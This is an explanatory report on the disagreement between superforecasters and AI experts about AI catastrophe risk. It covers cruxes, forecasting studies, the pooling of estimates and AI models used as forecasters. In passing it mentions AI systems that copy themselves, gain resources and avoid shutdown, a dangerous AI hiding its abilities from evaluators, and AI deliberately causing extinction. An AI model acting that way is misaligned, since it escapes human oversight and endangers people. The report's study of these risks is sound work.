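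Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are their estimates if the event happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ are their estimates if it doesn't. The study calculates *c* by combining the two people's probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less, and a negative one means they should expect to disagree more.

Suppose Alice puts the risk from AI at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, but only because Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. Both would put the risk at 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't, because Bob's estimate would drop to 0.4%. Their combined probability of AGI is 50%, so they can expect their disagreement to shrink by about 0.52 (the VOD), or 40%.

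### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

No real crux came close to that. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases).

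| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael's combined probability of the finding is about 22%. Their expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a 1.2-point reduction in the 22.7-percentage-point gap, though averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1 point.

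If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so the gap between them grows. It shrinks only if 2030 passes without such a finding and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

The expected effect is also small for a mathematical reason. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and weighting Yael's two possible future estimates by that probability gives an average of 22.9%, exactly the current estimate. Weighting them by the combined probability of 22% lowers the average to about 21.9%, which accounts for nearly all the expected narrowing. If Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the finding was, they could not have expected the gap to narrow at all. The same holds for any pair and any crux, so a good shared crux has to be an event whose likelihood the two people dispute.

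The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise their estimate to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Several events together might close more of the gap than any one of them, but the study included no questions that assumed more than one event. Adding up the separate effects would exaggerate the total, because if AI can copy itself, it is also more likely to show other dangerous abilities.

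### What would change each group's mind

The events that mattered most to the two groups were mostly different. The table gives median answers for six possible events by 2030. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
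| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

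Among the events that could happen by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind by people it already trusted, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall by about three-quarters, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because such a change of mind would be evidence. If people whose reasoning participants respect have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would change the participants' minds too.

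Neither group's median estimate would have changed with faster US economic growth by 2030, a law requiring tests before AI systems are released, or a partisan split over AI, though all three are popular topics in AI debates.

These conditional answers varied with the time allowed and between participants. One question described two AI disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing $10 billion in damage. With ten minutes to think, concerned participants gave a median risk of existential catastrophe of 37% if such events occurred. With an hour, their median was 17%, below their unconditional estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because a disaster can be both a sign that AI is dangerous and a reason for governments to act.

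Concerned participants also disagreed about the METR question. One would have cut their estimate from 60% to 3% if evaluators found the abilities. This participant reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have the abilities would probably hide them, so a system that revealed them would probably be safe.

### What they expected after 2030

The groups agreed that AI would probably become very capable, but differed widely on what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Participants were also asked when they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and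 the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few per cent of human tasks might be important and hard to automate, as self-driving cars had shown. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and AI might run out of useful training data. People might also decide not to use AI. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

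The question about displacement is hard to interpret, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement included people following the advice of AI systems that serve them well, or gradually merging with machines. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard displacement as bad. Part of the 405-year gap may therefore come from different ideas of what displacement means.

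The groups were closer to agreement when they considered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the world's population falling by more than half, and a collapse in well-being, with life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10 (it was about 5.7 in 2020–2022).

| Period in which AI causes severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
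| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The groups gave similar totals for whether AI would ever do great harm, but they disagreed more about what the harm would be and when it would come. For the period before 2100, the concerned group put most of its probability on extinction, especially extinction that AI brings about intentionally, which they put at 12%. The sceptics put that at about 0.02% and worried more about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state.

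The two groups disagreed about this century even when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

Many sceptics thought their own estimates were alarming. One said that the group regarded even a 1% risk as high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high".

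### Different starting points

Many of the arguments rested on different assumptions about how quickly the world changes. The sceptics thought that inventions usually take a long time to spread and that societies adapt as problems appear. Because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, they wanted strong evidence before believing it would end within 77 years. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, including large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. To them, the surprising claim was that humans would do well alongside something much more intelligent.

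They also disagreed about long chains of reasoning. Sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five such steps, the probability of extinction is about 97%. The result therefore depends on which outcome one treats as the default. It also depends on whether the steps are independent, since a flaw that makes one safeguard fail may make the others fail too.

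A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how hard the disagreement was to resolve. Wesley compared AI to a car with a stuck accelerator, whose driver may still be steering well but becomes very likely to crash as the car speeds up. Blake partly accepted the comparison, but thought forecasting extinction by 2100 was like forecasting a crash within one particular tenth of a mile. Blake also thought the world was so complicated that events would probably depart from any story about disaster. Wesley asked why nearly all unforeseen outcomes should be good.

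The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more worried. The concerned group gave much more weight to theory, and would have been far less worried if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment.

The worldview explanation is the least tested of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues based it on what participants wrote and said, and did not measure anyone's general outlook or compare the groups on a subject other than AI. They suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute. "Worldview" could also be a label for whatever disagreement the other explanations don't account for.

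Another study, using a very different method, suggests that the dispute is mainly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

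Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). That fits the sceptics' complaint about long chains of reasoning, but the difference is too small to explain much. Koçak and colleagues also analysed only the arguments guests made in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views.

### Who took part

The organisers deliberately chose two groups that disagreed strongly because they wanted to find out why. At the start, the concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics', while the AI experts' median for extinction in the XPT was only about eight times the superforecasters'. The study therefore can't show how far a typical superforecaster and a typical AI expert would move after the same eight weeks. With 11 people on each side, many of the crux rankings could also have been different with other participants.

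Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and some of the reading for the sceptics. The concerned group's 20% therefore doesn't show what AI experts in general believe. Rosenberg and colleagues say that recruiting participants this way answers complaints that the XPT lacked people who could make a compelling case for AI risk. If the foundation did find unusually good advocates, it is even more striking that the sceptics hardly changed their forecasts.

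Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records in short-run forecasting, so the disagreement was not simply between good forecasters and people who knew about AI.

### Cruxes that have moved since 2023

Most of the cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but at least one event has already happened. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was on the list of famous mathematics problems. The sceptics had given this kind of success a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics were somewhat less wrong.

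The result should do little to bring the groups together, because neither saw such an event as strong evidence about catastrophe, even though both had thought it unlikely. In 2023 the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. Of the eight concerned participants who answered, seven expected to become more worried and one less, but for the median participant in that group the answer was only about 0.3% as informative as perfect knowledge. The 20% in the table of possible events is a group median, so it doesn't show which way each person would move.

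Other cruxes have moved little or have become less likely. Participants gave a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem at the start of 2030. At the end of 2025, only 0.625% named technology of any kind. A collapse in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured both groups, but it now looks less likely because AI companies' revenue has grown quickly.

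The sceptics' most informative crux is whether the median superforecaster will put the risk at 5% or more. This is harder to judge because LEAP's mid-2026 summary gives no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe.

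## What a disagreement between the groups would show

In the XPT, the AI experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' (12% against 2.13%). The gap doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, because several different causes could have produced it:

- AI experts know things about the technology that make a catastrophe more likely than outsiders realise.
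- People who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI experts.
- Superforecasters start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and base rates fail for a new technology.
- Superforecasters know too little about AI to judge the danger.
- People adopt the views of their colleagues and friends.

More than one of these explanations may be true. A few weeks of reading should move superforecasters towards the experts if they only lack a basic grasp of AI, but it won't help much if the important knowledge takes years of research to acquire. The sceptics in the 2023 study, most of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their views, so basic ignorance was probably not their main reason for doubt.

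Base rates can mislead forecasters for a long time before anyone notices. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a worldwide disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. There is a 67% chance that 20 years will pass without one, and until it happens, forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2%. Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of slow technological change.

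Participants' friends and colleagues from before the XPT could have created the gap between the groups, but their teammates can't have, because the gap already existed when participants forecast privately, before they joined teams.

### Who becomes an expert

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Suppose that in both groups, attendees gave an average estimate of 15% and everyone else gave an average of 3%. The experts' average would then be about 8% and the superforecasters' about 4%, even if expertise made no difference to anyone's answer.

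Meetup attendance alone probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who had never attended a meetup answered zero, the experts' average could be at most 4.7 times the superforecasters' (42 divided by 9), though medians can differ by more. The 42% covers experts in every field, and the share may have been higher among the 30 or so AI experts. Some people may also have gone to a meetup because their work had already convinced them that AI was dangerous.

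The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that some people are more pessimistic about disasters in general. But the median expert's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 20%, only about twice the superforecasters' 9%, while the gap on AI was 5.6-fold. General pessimism therefore seems to explain part of the AI gap, and something specific to AI seems to explain the rest.

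LEAP recruited its experts more widely than the XPT did, and their estimates were lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. If the XPT's recruitment had raised its experts' estimate, a broader sample should give a lower one. But the surveys were almost four years apart, so experts may also have changed their minds.

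Forecasters are a selected group too. Sempere points out that Samotsvety expected much more change from AI than the forecasters the institute recruited, though both groups had good records. Someone who surveyed only Samotsvety could have concluded that skilled forecasters were more worried than AI experts.

Even if selection explained the whole gap, the experts could still be right. A person who becomes a seismologist because they fear earthquakes may correctly judge that a fault is dangerous. Selection only makes their worry weaker evidence of danger, since they would probably have been worried whatever the fault was like.

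### What different patterns would suggest

Surveying more groups would help to separate these explanations. The table shows some possible survey results, where "high" means close to the AI experts' 12% and "low" means close to the superforecasters' 2%. The fourth group is people with proven skill at forecasting AI specifically.

| Superforecasters | AI experts | Top market users | Skilled AI forecasters | Explanation favoured |
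|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | High | Knowledge of AI matters, and the other forecasters lack it |
| Low | High | Low | Low | Worried people become experts, or experts follow their peers |
| Low | High | High | High | Superforecasters rely too much on base rates or on one another |
| Low | High | High | Low | Market users have something else in common with experts, such as friends in the industry |
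| Low | High | Wide spread | Wide spread | People differ in worldview, whatever their skill |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Superforecasters have an unusual view, perhaps from their peers |
| All four similar | | | | The 2022 gap is out of date, or everyone now relies on the same sources |

The skilled AI forecasters would be the most informative addition, because they would have shown that they can turn knowledge of AI into accurate probabilities. If their estimates were also low, it would be hard to argue that superforecasters' estimates are low only because superforecasters don't understand AI. Top market users would add less, since many made their money on sport or elections. The three-group survey design described earlier, which includes a 40-question test of AI forecasting, could show which row is closest.

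In the XPT, participants' accuracy on near-term questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-run risk. This slightly favours a wide spread of estimates, but most of those questions weren't about AI.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far one of these patterns should change someone's mind. For each explanation, multiply its starting probability by the chance that it would produce the observed pattern, then divide by the total for all the explanations:

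P(explanation | pattern) = P(explanation) × P(pattern | explanation) / P(pattern)

Suppose a survey finds the pattern in the table's top row, where skilled AI forecasters agree with the experts and top market users agree with the superforecasters. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are based on the assumption that one explanation is the main cause of the gap, and the two explanations about knowledge are combined into one.

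| Main cause of the gap | Starting probability | Chance of this pattern | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 54% |
| Worried people become experts | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 11% |
| Misleading base rates | 20% | 30% | 0.06 | 21% |
| Peers | 20% | 20% | 0.04 | 14% |

The products add up to 0.28, and 0.15 divided by 0.28 is 54%. Knowledge and selection started out equally likely, but knowledge is now five times as likely as selection.

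That result depends on how the organisers found the skilled AI forecasters. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend their free time forecasting it, which could mean that many of the people with long records on AI questions come from the AI safety community. In that case, selection could easily produce the same pattern. If the chance that it would is 40% rather than 10%, the revised probabilities are 41% for knowledge and 32% for selection, so the survey results do little to distinguish these two explanations.

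### Agreement among people who read the same things

Groups that agree may have reached the same conclusion independently, or they may have read the same reports. Suppose a panel has an 80% chance of calling a risk serious if it is serious, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the risk is serious should move to 80% after one panel calls it serious, and to 94% after a second, independent panel agrees. If there is a 70% chance that the second panel repeats the first, its agreement should raise the estimate only to 83%.

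Panels on AI risk often see one another's figures. The XPT's organisers gave participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. Superforecasters and experts saw the same list and still disagreed, so the list alone could explain the gap only if one group gave it more weight. But it may have pulled the experts' answers closer together.

Later work has cited the experts' figure. In the introduction to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the median of 29 AI experts, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Readers who see the 3% in several papers may think that several groups reached it, when each paper is citing the same 29 people.

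Disagreement between groups is more informative when they share sources. If superforecasters and experts have read the same papers and still differ by a factor of five, they must be giving the papers different weight or drawing on something else.

### From missed progress to higher risk

A common argument for trusting the experts is that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they have probably underestimated AI risk as well. It needs four premises:

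1. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did.
2. They are still making the same mistake.
3. Faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. Their risk estimates were low because they expected slow progress.

The XPT's resolved AI questions support the claim about past progress, since experts gave the four outcomes in mathematics and reading two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that the tournament's forecasts of computing prices and the cost of the largest training run soon proved inaccurate. Superforecasters also gave later dates for transformative AI than researcher Ajeya Cotra's model did with the tournament's own forecasts as inputs, though they may have had good reasons to distrust the model.

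Superforecasters have not always been further off than experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that, in a LEAP survey published in February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. AI systems matched that score in July 2026, so all three groups probably expected too long a wait, but superforecasters were the closest.

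There is also evidence that forecasters still underestimate AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution in September. But superforecasters have already moved their AGI dates forward to roughly match the experts'. If both groups still underestimate AI, that is a reason to raise both groups' risk estimates, not to prefer the experts'.

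LEAP's experts think faster progress is more dangerous, as their forecasts for slow and rapid progress show. The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists both explained this by saying that governments and society would have less time to adapt. But some respondents expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

The argument's weakest claim is that slow timelines explain the low risk estimates. Even when the XPT's superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk was 1%, half of what the experts gave without that assumption.

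A better version of the argument is that a habit of expecting the future to resemble the past would lead forecasters to underestimate both AI test scores and the chance of a disaster. Superforecasters could reply that test scores had been rising for years, so forecasters only had to judge how fast the trend would continue, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Misjudging how fast scores would rise is weak evidence of misjudging the risk of a catastrophe, which has no trend behind it.

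The benchmark results also have a limited effect on the risk estimate. On the cautious calculation given earlier, they favoured the experts' view of progress by about 4 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally and applied that full 4-to-1 weighting to the groups' risk estimates would raise the combined estimate of catastrophe from 7% to 10%. Someone who thought accuracy about progress was only loosely related to accuracy about risk would raise it by much less.

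### What the agreement on timelines implies

By spring 2026, experts expected LEAP's panel to agree in 2050 that AGI exists, and superforecasters expected that agreement in 2047. The two groups also almost agreed on how important AI would become. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a 24% chance that AI's importance by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and superforecasters gave 23%. For importance comparable to the rise of humans, experts gave 11% and superforecasters 8.5%.

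If different timelines caused the 2022 gap in risk estimates, that gap should have closed too. The institute's summaries don't include the 2026 superforecaster median that would show whether it has. A median of about 5%, like the experts', would support the timelines explanation, while about 0.9% would mean the ratio hasn't changed since 2022. The XPT's follow-up suggests a figure in between. The ratio between the groups' extinction estimates was about a third lower when they assumed AGI by 2070, and a similar reduction here would put the superforecasters at about 1.3%.

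Earlier results also suggest that timelines explain only part of the gap. In the 2023 study, the sceptics and concerned participants agreed about what AI would probably be able to do by 2100 but disagreed widely about the danger.

Risk estimates can also change without a change in timelines. Between 2022 and 2026, the experts' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe fell by more than half, while their AGI forecasts stayed about the same. If the drop isn't due to differences in how the experts were recruited, experts probably changed their minds about how well people would handle AI.

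### AI systems as another panel

By 2026, AI systems could forecast about as well as the best people on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores came from 2024, when superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. But Metaculus, which recruits human forecasters for each new contest, has found similar results. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of the site's professionals beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

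In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI systems' estimates of catastrophic risk in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses the median estimate from four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The table compares the models' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe with those of the human groups.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
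| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI models' estimates are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts. If the models had reached them independently, this would be good evidence against some of the rival explanations. AI models didn't choose a career because they were worried about AI, so that kind of selection can't explain their estimates. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the models' main advantage is that they can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates and detailed analysis. If they do this for AI risk and still arrive at 12%, relying on base rates doesn't have to produce a low estimate.

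But the models probably didn't reach their estimates independently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before answering, so it can find the XPT and LEAP results. The models may also have learned the older figures in training. People who think AI risk is negligible have little reason to write about it, so much of the text on the subject probably comes from people who take it seriously. The training data could therefore have the same selection problem.

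AI systems often rely on other people's estimates when these are available. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, most of them AI systems, did worse than the prices they were given. Markets can't price extinction properly, and nobody can yet check the published surveys of long-run risk, so AI systems have no reliable estimates to copy on these questions.

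Four models also provide much less evidence than four separate panels. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent forecasts. Their estimates for 2050 still range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a fivefold difference almost as large as the one between superforecasters and experts in 2022.

Success on short-run questions may not carry over to AI risk. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and estimates of AI risk depend on several conditional judgements. Like human forecasters, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. Researchers can't test their long-range skill on old forecasts, as Tetlock did with people, because the models' training data includes the outcomes. Tests on already resolved questions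 are prone to leaking the answers, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

Researchers can, however, run the same model many times with different information, which is impossible with a person. They could block it from finding surveys of AI risk, or give it only one side's arguments. If its estimate fell from 12% to 4% without the surveys, the original estimate had mostly come from them. If it stayed at 12%, the model might have produced the figure without relying on surveys, or it might have learned the survey results in training. A model trained without those results would give a better test.

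### What a decision-maker can do with two numbers

Someone who has to make a decision could, for example, average the superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12%, which gives about 7%, or take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 5%. The two probabilities are equivalent to odds of 0.0218 to 1 and 0.136 to 1. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives 0.0545 to 1, or a probability of about 5%.

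The arithmetic mean is the right answer if only one group is correct and each is equally likely to be correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are estimating the same risk and each is as likely to estimate double the true odds as half.

If the groups have different evidence, neither method is right. For example, if everyone would have put the risk at 1% before studying the question, the superforecasters' evidence roughly doubled the odds and the experts' evidence multiplied them by 13.5. Someone with both sets of evidence, and no overlap between them, should multiply the odds by about 29 and put the risk at 23%. That is higher than either group's estimate because both groups found reasons to raise theirs.

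Pooling is reasonable when the groups answered the same question, nobody can tell which explanation of the gap is correct, and a moderate error in the estimate would do little harm. Dividing a research budget among several risks is a good example, because the amount for AI can change gradually with the estimate. The age of the figures may matter more than the method. Replacing the XPT experts' 12% with the LEAP experts' newer 5% lowers the average from 7% to 3.6%.

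Pooling estimates of different events produces a meaningless number. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts gave an average 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. In the first survey, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, while LEAP's question required the deaths of a tenth of humanity. LEAP's question about a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is a closer match. The experts' answers to that question imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, so the two panels may not disagree much.

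Pooling the forecasts can also make a policy decision depend on how they are averaged, when it should depend on which group is right. Suppose a safety law would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and a government considers the law's drawbacks as bad as an extra 0.6 percentage points of risk. The law is worth passing if the experts are right, because it removes 1.2 points of risk, but not if the superforecasters are right, because it removes only 0.2. If the government uses the average of the two forecasts, 7%, the law removes 0.7 points and is worth passing, but if it uses the geometric mean, 5%, the law removes only 0.5 points and is not.

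In this example, if each group is equally likely to be right, passing the law now has an expected net benefit of about 0.1 points. If the government could first find out which group is right, and pass the law only if it was the experts, the expected benefit would be 0.3 points. Readers who saw only the 7% wouldn't learn that research into the disagreement might be worth more than the law itself.

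Decision-makers can also analyze a decision separately with each group's estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers, treats the XPT's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological disasters, but notes that superforecasters and experts disagree substantially. In an analysis like this, the disagreement matters for the decision only if the two groups' figures lead to different policy recommendations. If they do, the analysis shows where better evidence would be most useful.

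Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, argues that people will never agree on subtle questions about their starting assumptions, but that science can produce evidence strong enough to overcome those differences. This process can be slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that anything like a scientific consensus took about 80 years to form.
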